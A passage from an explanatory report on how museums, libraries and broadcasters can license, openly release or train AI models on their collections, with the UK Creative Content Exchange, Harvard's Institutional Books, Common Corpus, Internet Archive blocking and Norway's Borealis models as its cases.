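This gives suppliers a lot of freedom over terms but less over customers. A museum that objected to large AI companies on principle might struggle to show a material risk, although it could still ask for strict conditions or a high price. Suppliers also carry nearly all the legal risk. If a photographer claims a museum sold pictures it did not own, the museum has to meet the claim and cover any costs to the host. If a buyer breaks the licence, the museum has to pursue the buyer alone.

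That is a heavy burden for an institution with one lawyer, and the government has offered to pay for part of it. UKRI's *R&D MAP Creative Content Exchange pilot* offered organisations outside the first group up to £125,000 each for rights clearance, better catalogue data, pricing advice and insurance for up to £1 million of liability. The grants do not pay for general digitisation, so they mostly help institutions that already have usable files. An institution that spends a full grant has to earn £125,000 for the public just to recover the grant.

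The Exchange is still at an early stage. In January officials described a twelve-month pilot, and the institutions expected a working platform in the summer. SXSW London's *Creative Content Exchange* advertised a live demonstration of a trial version at the festival. On 23 July, UKRI's *Creative Content Exchange* (2026) still described the platform as under development, with a "growing cohort" of institutions helping to shape it, and reported no buyers or sales. The pilot now runs until mid-2027. UKRI wants the newer suppliers' material on the platform by 30 April 2027 and wants the marketplace to pay for itself by 2030.

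Officials have acknowledged that they do not know whether developers will pay. Ruth Hannant of the culture ministry told peers that the pilot was meant to answer the question "we think there is lots of value in these things, is there?" It will also test whether suppliers can get fair value, and whether collections are worth more together than separately. They may be, because a developer might ignore one museum's captions but want a large, consistent set from twelve.

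The law firm Pinsent Masons doubts whether the Exchange can offer enough material, since developers need quantity as well as quality. It also recalls the Copyright Hub, an online licensing service that an earlier British government backed. The Intellectual Property Office promised in *Copyright Hub unlocks treasure trove of content* (2015) that the Hub's technology would transform the way copyright works online. According to Pinsent Masons, the Hub never succeeded as a universal licensing solution. The Exchange could fail in the same way if suppliers wait for buyers and buyers wait for material worth buying.

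### One licence for many publishers

PLS launched a different scheme in March 2026. An AI company would pay for a collective licence, which covers many rights holders, instead of negotiating with each publisher. Publishers of books, magazines, news and academic work can opt in, whether or not they belong to PLS, and supply the content they want to include. The Copyright Licensing Agency has built the store for this content, and the authors' collecting society is also involved. The licence would cover both training and retrieval. When the scheme launched, the agency had begun early discussions with AI companies, according to Tobitt.

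The two schemes suit different sellers. A small gardening magazine has little chance of negotiating with a large developer, but PLS can include its articles in a package that the developer may want. West says the scheme works best for collecting niche material from many owners. The magazine, however, gives up the chance to set its own terms for each buyer. The V&A can still set its own terms on the Exchange, but it has to negotiate them itself.

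A national library holds millions of books whose rights belong to others, so it could not clear them one by one for the Exchange. If the books' publishers joined PLS, a developer could get permission through the collective licence. The developer might still need the library's scans of older books, because a publisher may have no digital file of a novel from 1961. The library could then charge for the scan, while the publisher and author were paid for the text. Such an arrangement would not require the library to sell rights it does not have, but PLS has not announced one.

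### What the contract has to settle

A public body needs to settle at least six matters before handing over any files. The Exchange's standard agreement covers some of them and leaves others to the licence between supplier and buyer.

| Term | What the parties need to decide | Position under the Exchange's pilot agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Training, retrieval or both, and whether the buyer may share the data | Buyers may seek data for "development, innovation and research"; the supplier's licence sets the limits |
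| Exclusivity | Whether the institution can sell the same material to others | Suppliers list material on a non-exclusive basis |
| Duration | When the buyer must stop using the files, and what happens to its models | The listing runs to 31 December 2026 and then renews automatically; the supplier sets the length of each licence |
| Attribution | Where the buyer must name the institution | Left to the supplier's licence |
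| Deletion | Which copies the buyer must destroy | The supplier takes its material off the platform within 14 working days of leaving; the buyer's copies are a matter for the licence |
| Payment to contributors | Who pays writers, performers and other rights holders | The supplier clears the rights and pays any royalties |

Duration and deletion are the hardest licence terms to get right. Suppose a film archive licenses 10,000 hours of interviews for three years, and the developer trains a speech model in the first year. When the licence ends, the developer can delete the recordings, but their effect on the model will remain. The archive could require the developer to retire the model, which would probably put off most buyers. It could instead let the developer keep that model but forbid further training on the recordings, and charge a price that reflects the lasting use. The archive should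 also specify whether the developer may use the old model as the base for a new one, since a three-year licence could otherwise become permanent in effect.

Licences need to define permitted uses with similar care. A broadcaster might allow the same recordings to be used to train speech recognition but not to clone presenters' voices. It would also want to stop a buyer from passing the files to another company.

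An archive can pay contributors a fixed sum or a share of the licensing income. A fixed sum is simple, but contributors get nothing more if the archive later licenses the same recordings to other companies. A share rises and falls with the income, but the archive has to keep track of thousands of people and may send many of them tiny amounts. An institution that kept all the money would add to creators' complaints about AI. Five British creators' organisations, including Equity and the Society of Authors, warned in early 2026 that generative AI was already reducing their members' work and income.

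### Does the public pay twice?

The main objection to licensing is that taxpayers and licence fee payers have already paid for these collections. If a company trains a chatbot on them and charges people to use it, the public pays again. Charles Alloncle, the French inquiry's rapporteur, raised a similar objection to Madelen, INA's streaming service, which costs just under 30 euros a year. He asked why French people should subscribe to see archives that belong to them. Lacroix replied that taxpayers had also paid for the railways and still bought tickets. He said that without subscription income, INA could not pay rights holders and would need more public money to keep the service going.

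His comparison works better for AI companies than for viewers. A developer uses the archive commercially and on a large scale, and its fee can reduce what taxpayers have to contribute. So the objection is a reason to charge a proper price rather than to refuse to sell. But nobody knows what that price is. Nandy told peers there was no agreed price because there was no marketplace, and the first institutions to sell may well charge too little.

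A second part of the objection is that the largest companies gain most, because they can afford the best collections and have the computers to use them. Non-exclusive terms prevent the worst outcome, in which one company buys a nation's broadcasts and shuts out its rivals. They also lower the price, since a company will usually pay more for something its competitors cannot have. A public body has good reason to accept a lower price, because its purpose is to serve the whole public, and an exclusive deal could leave universities and small domestic developers without access.

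Non-exclusive terms do little for a start-up that can't afford the fee. A company with 50 billion euros in revenue can easily pay a flat charge of 500,000 euros, but a company with 1 million can't. If the archive charged 0.01 per cent of revenue instead, the large company would pay 5 million euros and the small one 100. Revenue is an imperfect measure, because a new AI company may have raised billions from investors before it sells anything. An archive could base the price on the computing power used in training, or set a minimum fee for well-funded companies. It would also need to stop large companies from getting the lower rate through a small partner.

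Tiered prices can narrow the gap between large and small developers but not close it, because a large developer can combine the archive with far more data and sell the result to far more people. The Exchange's agreement lets each supplier set its own prices and requires no discount for small buyers. Pinsent Masons points out that, unless the platform reviews the fees, smaller creators would still have to set a price and negotiate with much larger companies. A small museum would have the same problem.

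Publishing the prices would help the next institution negotiate and let the public judge whether a sale was worth it. The Exchange's agreement treats both parties as subject to the Freedom of Information Act, so a journalist could ask a national museum what it charged. But the agreement lets the museum decide whether an exemption applies, and AI companies often want the prices they pay kept secret.

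## The case for open release

An institution that releases its material openly doesn't have to vet buyers or keep prices secret. Anyone can download the files, and a university gets them on the same terms as Google. Open release mostly suits works in the public domain, which anyone may copy because their copyright has expired or never existed. Libraries hold a great many of these works, while broadcasters hold very few.

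### What librarians want

A library with a rare copy of an 1870 novel owns the physical book but not the text, and many librarians think that scanning it should not change this. Europeana, the European Union's platform for digitised heritage, argued in its 2010 Public Domain Charter that works in the public domain should stay there after digitisation. The charter predates chatbots, but its reasoning applies to AI training too because it does not depend on how people use the copies.

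Librarians also appeal to their mandate. Norway's national library, for example, has to make its collection available as well as preserve it. A reading room is enough for someone who wants one book, but a researcher tracing a word through a million books needs the digital files.

The third argument concerns competition. Creative Commons' *Towards a Books Data Commons for AI Training* (2024) points out that researchers and entrepreneurs struggle to get digital books in large numbers. Some developers had turned to Books3, a set of more than 170,000 books that probably came from a website with no right to distribute all of them. Books3 featured in lawsuits against OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta and Bloomberg, and it eventually went offline after a copyright complaint.

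Large companies can survive a lawsuit over training data, but small developers often withdraw their models or datasets. The maker of GEITje, a Dutch language model, took it down after complaints about the text used to train it. *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) uses this and other cases to argue for data with clear rights. Such withdrawals also leave other researchers unable to repeat work that relied on the model or dataset. A library that checks the rights to its books before releasing them can spare small developers much of this risk.

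### Harvard's million books

Harvard is a private university, but its library faces much the same problems as a national library when it releases books. Google began scanning Harvard's collection in 2006. Nearly twenty years later, the Institutional Data Initiative, a group at Harvard Law School Library, retrieved the scans from Google and turned them into a dataset called Institutional Books.

*Institutional Books 1.0* (Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues, 2025) describes how its team selected books for a dataset. The team could retrieve 1,004,977 of the 1,075,899 volumes listed in Google's system. It looked up each one in the rights database of HathiTrust, a digital library that research libraries share, and kept those marked as public domain or as free of rights. After dropping those without usable text, it had 983,004 volumes containing 242 billion tokens. Some of these books are in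 the public domain only in the United States, so a developer in Europe still has to check their rights status.

About 60 per cent of the volumes on Google's list are dated between 1820 and 1920. Almost a third have no usable date, so that century accounts for nearly nine in ten of the dated volumes. English makes up 44 per cent of the tokens, German 17 and French 14. Each of 105 languages has more than 10 million tokens, which could matter a good deal to someone working on one of the smaller ones.

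The scanned text scores about 88 out of 100 on two measures of quality, one from Google and one from a program called OCRoscope, but neither score is an error rate. OCRoscope identifies the language of a whole document, then tests whether every run of seven words still looks like that language. One garbled word can therefore damage seven overlapping runs. If 85 per cent of the words on a page were correct and the errors fell at random, about 32 per cent of the runs would be free of errors (0.85⁷ ≈ 0.32), although the program can still recognise the language of many damaged runs.

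Langlais and colleagues give an example from a French newspaper of January 1793. OCRoscope scored it at 59, while the French national library estimated that 85 per cent of the words in the document were valid. Both figures could be right, so a score of 88 doesn't mean that 12 per cent of Harvard's words are wrong. The average also hides some very bad pages, especially those with tables, graphs or sheet music.

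*Institutional Books — Enriched Text* (Lowry-Duda, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2026) describes the second version, which the group released in August 2026. A developer who cleaned the books like web text and kept only the English would lose half of Harvard's collection. The new version mostly labels material instead of deleting it. It marks the language of each paragraph, flags paragraphs that also appear elsewhere, and separates indexes and title pages from the main text. It does delete page numbers, running headers and pages that Google scanned twice. Users can remove whatever else they do not need without each repeating the same cleaning, which most helps those with little money to spend on it.

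### Common Corpus and the libraries behind it

PleIAs, a French AI company, led the work on a much larger collection called Common Corpus. The material is either in the public domain or under an open licence, which lets anyone reuse a work on simple conditions such as crediting the author. It includes government documents, scientific papers, software code and Wikipedia, but the largest part is old books and newspapers.

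| | Institutional Books (first release) | Common Corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 983,004 volumes; 242 billion tokens | 517 million documents; about 2 trillion tokens, of which 886 billion come from books and newspapers |
| Main languages, by tokens | English 44%, German 17%, French 14% | English 48%, French 14%, German 6% |
| Dates | Mostly 1820 to 1920 | From the seventeenth century or earlier to the 2020s |
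| Quality of scanned text | Averages about 88 out of 100 | Varies widely between sources |
| Terms of use | Non-commercial use only, after registration | Any purpose, under each document's own licence |

National libraries supplied much of the historical text in Common Corpus. It obtained 289,000 books and nearly three million issues of newspapers and periodicals through the French national library's open data programme, which offers both complete downloads and access by program. The Library of Congress provides its digitised American newspapers as raw text, and New Zealand's national library supplied newspapers that include some articles in Māori. Luxembourg contributed only 24,415 newspaper issues, from 1841 to 1879, but they include text in Luxembourgish, which few corpora contain. Europeana's newspapers, from 23 libraries, added 21 billion tokens. Outside Common Corpus, the British Library's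 *blbooks* dataset offers digitised books on Hugging Face, a site where developers share data and models.

Where a library had not already settled the rights, the PleIAs team applied its own rules. Most authors outside the United States had to have been dead for 70 years. If the team could not identify the author, it generally kept only works from before 1884, a cautious date that assumes the author might have lived 70 years after publication and then adds the 70 years of copyright after death. But some source collections run much later, with the German newspapers going up to 1957 and the Europeana collection to 1990, so a careful user would check the later issues before relying on the public domain label.

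Poor scans also left errors in the text, so the team built a language model, OCRonos, to correct them. Langlais and colleagues acknowledge that on badly damaged pages it can rewrite the text rather than correct it. General readers may welcome a more readable page, but a historian needs to know whether a sentence came from a newspaper in 1793 or from a model in 2024. A library that publishes corrected text should keep the uncorrected version next to it, as Harvard's group has done.

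Open release also leaves large gaps. Common Corpus has about 36 billion tokens of Latin but only about 1.6 billion of Norwegian, less than 0.1 per cent of the total. The number of volumes in Harvard's dataset drops sharply in the 1930s, where the American public domain ends. Most of the Norwegian text a developer would want is still in copyright, so a library cannot simply give it away.

Broadcasters have even less to release under these rules, since radio only became common in the 1920s and American copyright in sound recordings can last longer than the usual 95 years. They could put an open licence on programmes whose rights they fully own. Common Corpus already includes transcripts of about two million YouTube videos whose uploaders chose such a licence. But a typical programme contains music, agency footage and performances whose rights holders never agreed to open licensing.

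### Who gains most

The hardest objection to open release is that the richest companies can make the most of it, because they have the computers to use a collection at once and a history department does not. Microsoft and OpenAI funded Harvard's first release with unrestricted gifts, and by the second release Meta and the trading firm Jane Street were also funding the Harvard group. Burton Davis, a Microsoft lawyer, called it "a prudent decision to start with public domain data" because it was less controversial, according to extracts from an Associated Press report on infoDOCKET (2025). This funding does not prove that the companies shaped the collection.

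The size of the benefit is harder to judge. Alibaba trained its Qwen 3 models on 36 trillion tokens. All of Institutional Books would add less than 1 per cent to that, and a company of Alibaba's size could probably pay to scan another library. By contrast, Harvard's books supplied 97.7 per cent of the training text for TypewriterLM, a model of English from before 1913, and its developers could hardly have built it without them. Another historical model, talkie-1930, also draws on the collection, as does K2-V2, a general model that anyone can download.

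These three examples come from Lowry-Duda and colleagues, and they favour the librarians' case. The developers in them are also the users most likely to be visible, because they published what they did. A company that trained a private model on the same books would have little reason to announce it.

Open data removes only one of a small developer's disadvantages. Langlais and colleagues say that Common Corpus alone is large enough only for small models. Training the larger of their two test models took 23,040 hours on Nvidia H100 chips, or nearly ten days on a hundred of them. That model has 1.2 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. France's culture ministry and supercomputing agency helped with the corpus. A government that wants universities to compete probably has to provide computing time as well as data.

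Still, the objection gives libraries little reason to keep old books closed. If Harvard withdrew its collection, the largest companies would lose little, while developers of historical models would lose nearly everything. Libraries also give up less income through open release than it might seem, because a buyer could usually share public domain texts unless a contract forbade it.

Earlier open releases also limit what a library can do later. The Dutch national library now bars commercial developers from harvesting its sites, including Delpher, but it cannot recall the copies of about 50,000 Delpher books and periodicals in Dutch that are in Common Corpus, where anyone may use them for any purpose.

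### The Internet Archive

Open access causes a sharper conflict when the material is still in copyright. The Internet Archive, an American non-profit, has saved web pages since 1996 and lets the public read old versions for free through its Wayback Machine. It has saved more than a trillion pages, according to Kennedy in *The Internet Archive faces a new threat*. A newspaper may block AI crawlers from its own site and still worry that developers will collect its articles from the Archive.

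In January 2026, Nieman Lab's *The Weekly Wrap* (2026) reported that The Guardian, The New York Times, the Financial Times and many Gannett papers were blocking or limiting the Internet Archive. Sandlin (2026), in *Help save Internet Archive's Wayback Machine by signing this petition*, adds The Atlantic to the list. Reddit had blocked the Archive in 2025.

Counts of the blocks depend on which sites people examined. In April, Fortune (2026), citing Wired, reported that 241 sites, including 23 news organisations, denied access to the Archive's crawler. In May, Nieman Lab found that more than 340 local news sites in the United States limited the Archive, and Techdirt's *340 Local News Outlets Now Blocking The Internet Archive* (2026) repeated that figure. The two totals may overlap, so they can't be added together. Many of the local sites belong to five owners, which Techdirt lists as USA Today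 Co., McClatchy, Advance Local, MediaNews Group and Tribune Publishing. A few decisions at head offices probably explain much of the number.

The publishers mostly say they support the Archive's work. Robert Hahn, who handles licensing at The Guardian, was worried about its API, through which other programs can request data in bulk. He called it "an obvious place" for AI companies to plug in their machines, according to Pixel Envy's *Publishers Are Restricting Internet Archive, Access Attempting to Avoid A.I. Scraping*. He considered the Wayback Machine less risky because its contents are less organised. The Financial Times blocks any bot that tries to copy its subscriber-only pages, including those from OpenAI and the Archive.

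News sites have reasons besides AI for blocking the Internet Archive. The Conversation's *News sites are locking out the Internet Archive to stop AI crawling* (2026) notes that some readers use archived copies to get round paywalls, and that publishers hope to sell their back catalogues to AI companies. A free copy in the Archive could lower the price of both a subscription and a training licence.

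Mark Graham, who runs the Wayback Machine, calls the Internet Archive "collateral damage" in a fight between publishers and AI companies. In The Next Web's *News publishers are blocking the Internet Archive’s Wayback Machine*, he calls the publishers' reasoning "unfounded" because the Archive limits bulk downloads and large-scale automated copying. He argues that any danger comes from how people take pages out of the Archive, which it controls, rather than from its saving them.

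Graham is right to separate the two, but publishers have to rely on someone else's controls. Common Corpus shows that developers can take a lot from the Archive, since its team extracted about two million books there. The team was entitled to those books because they were in the public domain, so they are not evidence that anyone has taken news articles the same way. Hahn, too, was describing a risk rather than a known case.

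The damage to the historical record is easier to see. Kennedy used the Wayback Machine to trace how The New York Times changed its reporting of an explosion at Ahli Arab Hospital in Gaza City in October 2023. The Times and other outlets first reported that Israeli forces had bombed the hospital, and later had to back away from that unverified claim. Readers need an outside copy to check because a publisher's own archive may contain only the final version, and the publisher has an interest in how its mistakes look.

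Pages also disappear when a newspaper changes its software, gets a new owner or goes bankrupt. Hackaday's *News Sites Are Blocking Internet Archive Over AI Scraping Fears* (2026) predicts that researchers will turn to paid services such as ProQuest, which not everyone can afford. Local papers are probably most at risk, since fewer people are likely to have kept copies of a council report than of a New York front page. EFF, an American digital rights group, argues that blocking non-profit archivists is the wrong response even if publishers have a fair complaint about AI. It also thinks there is a strong case that AI training is lawful, but its argument about archives does not depend on that.

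A publisher could address most of its concern by letting the Archive save its pages while restricting who can retrieve them in bulk. The Guardian seems closest to this, as it says it worked with the Archive on limits instead of shutting it out. The Archive could also delay public access to new articles for a year, or apply each newspaper's rules on AI training to the copies it holds, which those rules do not currently cover. Under legal deposit, national libraries already collect many works that they may not put online.

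### Conditions on open data

Libraries with public domain collections have more freedom, and several have looked for an option between unrestricted release and no access. The simplest is bulk downloads, which the French national library offers. These reduce the load on a library's servers. The library can also publish corrected files, though it may never learn who downloaded the old ones.

Harvard's group asks users to accept its terms and leave contact details before they download the text, though anyone can see the catalogue data without registering. Cargnelutti and colleagues explain that the group wanted the details to involve people in the early use of the data. Comments from early users shaped the second version. The group also held back the page images at first but offered to share them with researchers and libraries, and hoped that this "minor friction" would help to build relationships.

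The conditions on commercial users are more contentious. The Institutional Data Initiative releases *Institutional Books 1.0* for non-commercial use only, forbids users to pass the data on, and requires anyone with commercial plans or ties to write to it first. In a message to a Wikimedia research mailing list, the group's director, Greg Leppert, described the terms as temporary. He wanted to favour open and non-commercial users while gaining support from companies, and eventually to release everything on more traditional open terms.

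Critics replied that the rule would burden the wrong people. In *License discussion* on Hugging Face, PatentPilotAI (2025) predicted that big AI companies would find a way to use the books while everyone else stayed away. Another participant worried about researchers who want to publish their models for any use, including commercial use. A start-up with three employees also has to ask first, just as Microsoft does. Because the data can't be passed on, a project like Common Corpus could not include Harvard's files without special permission.

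Harvard may not have been free to set its own terms. A librarian in the same discussion quoted a contract between Google and the British Library that requires the library to use "best endeavours" to stop others from downloading Google's scans for commercial purposes. The librarian argued that most libraries in the programme had signed something similar because governments would not pay for scanning. Another participant thought Harvard had set its own limits. The dispute remains unsettled, but the British Library contract shows that when a company pays to scan a public domain book, the scan can come with contractual restrictions.

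Such conditions are also hard to enforce. Harvard has no copyright in a novel from 1870, so its terms work mainly as a contract with the people who accept them. Someone who gets the text from a third party probably hasn't agreed to those terms.

A temporary advantage for small and non-commercial users still seems reasonable, provided it ends. Leppert's group promised a permissive licence in June 2025, but in September 2026 a dataset derived from the books still carried the Institutional Data Initiative's early-access terms, including the non-commercial rule. A library that copied this approach could announce an end date at the start and exempt companies below a certain size. It could charge large companies for services that cost it money, such as new scans or fast delivery, and leave the text free.

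## The case for building public models

A library can train a model on newspaper articles it isn't allowed to distribute, and then give the model away. The National Library of Norway has done this with newspapers still in copyright. Anyone can use what the model has learned about the language, while the articles stay with the library and their owners.

The library does this under an agreement it signed with the licensing organisation Kopinor on 19 December 2025. During 2026, it released its first models trained under the agreement, called Borealis.

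### Why a small language might need its own models

When Norway's National Museum tested a new search tool for its collection, a search for *redsel*, the Norwegian word for dread, returned red paintings. The tool used embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers so that a program can compare meanings. According to the museum's *A Norwegian embedding model for the collection*, it had tried multilingual models from Google, OpenAI and Voyage, and all of them treated Norwegian as a thin layer over English. The museum then tried the National Library's own small model, which did find *The Scream*, though switching involved a trade-off.

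Supporters of public models expect problems like this to persist, because a company with customers worldwide has little reason to fix something that affects fewer than six million people. In *Norden sammen for bedre språkmodeller*, Teigland (2026) likewise argues on behalf of Norway's Language Council that the Nordic countries should develop their own models, because they are a small market for the technology giants, whose interests do not always match the region's.

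In *A National Library, Language Models and Recilience*, the library's AI adviser, Brygfjeld (2025), lists social resilience and democracy among the things at stake, as well as language and culture. Elsewhere Brygfjeld asks whether Norway can risk depending entirely on companies in other parts of the world. Erik Velldal, a professor at the University of Oslo, complained in *Big steps towards a Norwegian answer to ChatGPT* (Aakre, 2024) that outsiders could not see into these companies' models, which he called "black boxes".

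The National Library also has advantages that a start-up lacks. It already has the text, after twenty years of scanning, it can negotiate for the whole country at once, and it does not need to make a profit from the result. In 2025 it took on providing language models for free use, with money for computing and for 10 to 12 new posts, which would bring its AI staff to about 20. It could also cite Mímir, an experiment in which models trained with copyrighted Norwegian text did better than models trained without it.

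Other institutions have reasoned similarly. Sweden's national library has trained speech recognisers, and Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, has built speech tools for the Māori language. But Norway has gone furthest in agreeing terms with rights holders, and both its contract with them and the model licence are public.

### What the library may use

Kopinor's *Agreement on the use of copyright-protected material* lets the library copy the text of Norwegian newspapers, turn it into a corpus and train models on it. Kopinor signed for 23 organisations, including the unions of journalists, authors and composers. Most of their members' work is not covered, however, because the agreement leaves out:

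- photographs, illustrations, sound and film
- trade papers, magazines and the weekly press
- newspapers and single articles that publishers have chosen to withhold
- specialised models that could deliver news services.

The agreement covers only the press, so it also excludes books. According to Brygfjeld, the library negotiated over newspapers and literature in parallel.

The newspaper text must also meet a minimum age, which the parties describe differently. The contract covers newspapers published "up to one year from the date of publication", which readers could easily take to mean articles less than a year old. Kopinor says this means "newspaper content that is more than one year old". The National Library of Norway counts back from the day it publishes a model, which it says creates "a rolling cutoff date".

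These readings can differ by months. Suppose the library trains a model in January 2027 and publishes it in July. If it counts back from publication, it can use articles from as late as July 2026, some of them six months old when training begins. Kopinor's wording seems to require an article to be a year old before the library trains on it. The difference has had no effect so far, because the data for the August 2026 models stops at 1 January 2025. Greger (2026) points out in *Historisk KI-avtale gir norske journalister flere tusen på konto før jul* that the newest articles are worth most, so the difference could matter later.

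### Writers who never signed

A newspaper from 1994 contains work by many people who have never joined any of Kopinor's organisations. A retired teacher, for example, may have written a weekly column and kept the rights to it. The library could not trace every such person, and an ordinary collective licence would not cover them.

Norway deals with this through an extended collective licence. It works in three steps:

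1. An organisation that represents many rights holders in a field obtains approval from the state. In this case, the Norwegian Industrial Property Office has to approve Kopinor.
2. The organisation negotiates an agreement with the user on behalf of its members.
3. The law extends that agreement to other rights holders in the same field, so the user may copy their work on the same terms.

The teacher's columns can then go into the corpus without anyone asking her first. She can have them removed, but only if she finds out they are there. In that respect the arrangement resembles the opt-outs that Australia's broadcasters rejected, but it also gives outsiders a claim to payment and terms that an organisation of writers and publishers has negotiated. The library already relied on the same kind of licence to provide online access to older Norwegian books.

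The contract also sets out who pays if an outsider objects. Kopinor normally covers the claim and the library's costs, as long as the library has paid its fee and kept to the agreement. If the law on extended licences turns out not to cover this use at all, the library and Kopinor split the cost equally. A museum on Britain's Creative Content Exchange has much less protection, because it has to pay such claims itself.

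### Keeping the articles in the library

The library may share its models but not the corpus. A company that wants the newspaper text has to get permission from the rights holders, and the library will then help deliver the files. Norwegian universities may train research models on the material where the library allows it, and can release them under the same licence as the library's models.

Publishers can also keep a list of articles they want removed because of defamation, privacy, copyright or any other reason they consider relevant. They update the list every three months, and the library must then delete those articles from the corpus. If a court finds that a 2019 article defamed a shop owner, for example, the library will leave it out of later training, but models already trained on it will stay as they are.

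Publishers may withhold their text, but if so many leave that the remaining text no longer represents the language, genres and periods the library needs, the library can renegotiate or end the agreement. Publishers also have a reason to stay, because participants may use the library's models for news services that its licence forbids to others.

The parties cannot end the agreement in the ordinary way before 1 January 2028. If they end it then, models that have "already been trained and shared" will remain available, so a council that has built a service on Borealis can keep using it. But the wording does not clearly protect a model that the library has trained but not yet released. The library would also have no right to train new models on the newspapers, so its models would slowly go out of date.

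### What the newspapers earn

The state pays 45 million kroner for 2026, about 5 per cent of the library's 2025 operating budget, and the fee rises with consumer prices after that. Norway has about 5.6 million residents, so the cost is roughly 8 kroner each, or 70 euro cents. The August models used 3.5 billion words of licensed newspaper text, so the first year's fee is just over 0.01 kroner per word.

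No one knows whether that is a fair price. Pernille Børset, head of legal at the publishers' association MBL, told Greger that the right fee had been hard to set because nobody had done this before. MBL plans to review the fee and the conditions before the first two years are up.

Publishers keep half of the money and the other half goes to writers. After setting aside amounts for freelancers and the news agency NTB, each newspaper divides the writers' half equally among its own writers. Photographers get nothing because the models are trained only on text. The highest payments are nearly 10,000 kroner. A writer at Aftenposten, a large Oslo daily, can expect perhaps 2,000 to 4,000 kroner, while a writer at a small local paper often gets more because fewer colleagues share the money.

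This way of paying people is crude, because a reporter who joined last year may get as much as one who has contributed to the archive for thirty years. Dag Idar Tryggestad, who leads the journalists' union, defended it by saying that a more individual system would need its own staff and cost millions of kroner. With payments this small, he is probably right. MBL's *Nå skal språkmodell-millionene deles ut!* (2026) announced on 18 November that the money was ready, so Norway has at least shown that a collective deal can pay journalists within a year.

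### A free model with conditions

Anyone can download the models and use them for free, including in commercial products. The National Library of Norway's *NB-License* (2026) adapts Apache 2.0, a common open-source licence, but adds conditions. Users must not deliberately recreate the training data. They must not use the names of the library, the writers or the publishers to promote a product without written permission. They also must not offer a service whose main purpose is to replace access to the licensed newspapers, unless they have a separate agreement with the owners.

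The restrictions on recreating data and replacing newspapers are why the library itself does not call the licence open source. The Open Source Initiative's definition, which most programmers follow, requires a licence to let people use the software for any purpose. A start-up could use Borealis to build a tool for drafting letters to a landlord, but not an app that mainly summarises Aftenposten's articles. The app would break the licence even if it fetched the articles through retrieval and used the model only to summarise them.

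A company that adapts Borealis also has to impose these conditions on its own customers. The same applies if it trains another model on practice questions generated with Borealis, because the licence counts the second model as a derivative. The National Library of Norway's *FAQ on the model license* (2026) explains that users also have to follow another developer's licence, because the library starts from that developer's model.

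These limits will probably never affect most schools and companies. They are more awkward for anyone checking whether the model has memorised newspaper articles, since the obvious test is to try to make it reproduce them. The agreement with Kopinor lets research institutions use the models internally without being bound by the licence terms, but independent researchers and journalists don't have that option.

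The library is responsible for enforcement and has promised Kopinor that it will look for breaches. It first sends a warning, then ends the user's licence if the problem continues. That should work against a company with a public app, but it won't do much about someone who runs a downloaded model on a private server, where the library cannot see what it does.

### What Borealis is

The library released the first Borealis models on 26 May 2026, in five sizes. The smallest has 270 million parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and the largest has 27 billion. All of them start from Gemma 3, a family of models that Google lets others download and adapt.

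Each model came in two versions. The full version's training included about 10,000 exercises in writing headlines or opening paragraphs, based on licensed newspapers. The open version had the same training without those exercises. The National Library of Norway (2026) reports that, in this rough comparison, the full models did slightly better on some measures. The library sensibly gives this result little weight, since 10,000 exercises are a tiny part of what a newspaper archive could provide.

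Borealis did best on Norwegian language and knowledge and on following instructions. NorMistral, another Norwegian model, remained very strong on some Sámi and translation tasks, and Gemma itself on several general measures. Some of the tests come from a set that the library built but had not yet described in a paper. The library also gave the released models safety training, which made them safer but usually lowered their scores slightly.

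A second generation followed in August. Sigma2's *Norwegian language models Borealis and the compute behind it* (2026) reports that the library this time used newspaper text in pre-training as well as fine-tuning. Sigma2 runs Norway's supercomputers and provided the computing power, so it has an interest in the project's success.

NbAiLab's *borealis2-26b-a4b-preview*, the library's description of a test version dated 21 August, gives unusually full figures for the training data. The model starts from Google's Gemma 4 and has 26 billion parameters, of which it uses about 4 billion at a time. The library trained it further on 47.6 billion words, many of them repeated. It included most of the Nynorsk text ten times so that Bokmål, the more common of Norway's two written standards, would not dominate.

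| Language | Words collected | Words after repetition | Share of collected words from licensed newspapers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bokmål | 24.3 billion | 24.3 billion | 13% |
| Nynorsk | 1.1 billion | 11.1 billion | 29% |
| Six Sámi languages | 50 million | 219 million | 0.2% |
| Whole collection, including other languages | 35.9 billion | 47.6 billion | 10% |

The newspapers matter most for Nynorsk, where they supply more than a quarter of the text. The government wants models for Sámi as well as Norwegian, but the licensed newspapers contain only about 82,000 words of Sámi, roughly the length of one novel. Spending more on the same newspapers would not fix this shortage of Sámi text.

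The figures also complicate the claim that a public body can train lawfully. Nearly four fifths of the words collected come from three large sets of web pages and PDF files, which the library's paid agreement with Kopinor does not cover. The library may well have another good legal basis for using them, such as a copyright exception.

The agreement opens with the accusation that "global technology giants" are building AI that is "largely based on unlawful use of copyrighted works", but it expressly does not cover any training a base model went through before the library got it. Kopinor had practical reasons to accept this, since the library cannot license text on Google's behalf. But if the accusation is fair, a Norwegian model that starts from Google's Gemma may still benefit from the unlawful use of copyrighted works.

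Nygård-Hansen (2026) points out in *Norge betalte for teksten, men grunnmodellen er Googles* that Norway has gained control over its training data, how it adapts the models and where they run, but the foundation model is still American. Wilfred Østgulen, the library's IT director, said at the August launch that Norway had to work this way to have any chance, given its starting position. Google cannot easily take back models the library has already downloaded, but it could stop releasing new ones. The library would then have to find another base model or train its own from scratch.

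Few people seem to be using the models so far. The largest of the first generation had 698 downloads on Hugging Face in late May, within days of its release, and the August test version later showed 293 in a month. Download counts are a poor measure of use, because one download can serve a whole city and people can choose between many versions of the same model. Sigma2's chief executive, Hildegunn Vada, said at the launch that ninth-graders in one municipality would soon be asking a chatbot for help with their homework. Adoption by many schools would be much better evidence of use than the number of downloads.

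### How GPT-NL pays its suppliers

The Dutch economics ministry has provided 13.5 million euros for GPT-NL, a model trained from scratch. The research organisation TNO, the Netherlands Forensic Institute and SURF, which runs computing for Dutch universities, are building it. More than 30 news titles and the news agency ANP have given the project access to over 20 billion tokens of journalism, according to Bourgeus and Komorowski (2026), in *Mapping Europe’s AI Media Landscape*.

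Suppliers who join GPT-NL's revenue-sharing scheme divide half of the net revenue from professional licences in proportion to their contribution. The other half pays for running and improving the model.

| | Norway's Borealis | GPT-NL |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Google's Gemma models | Training from scratch |
| Payment to suppliers | 45 million kroner a year from the state, adjusted for inflation | Half of net revenue from professional licences |
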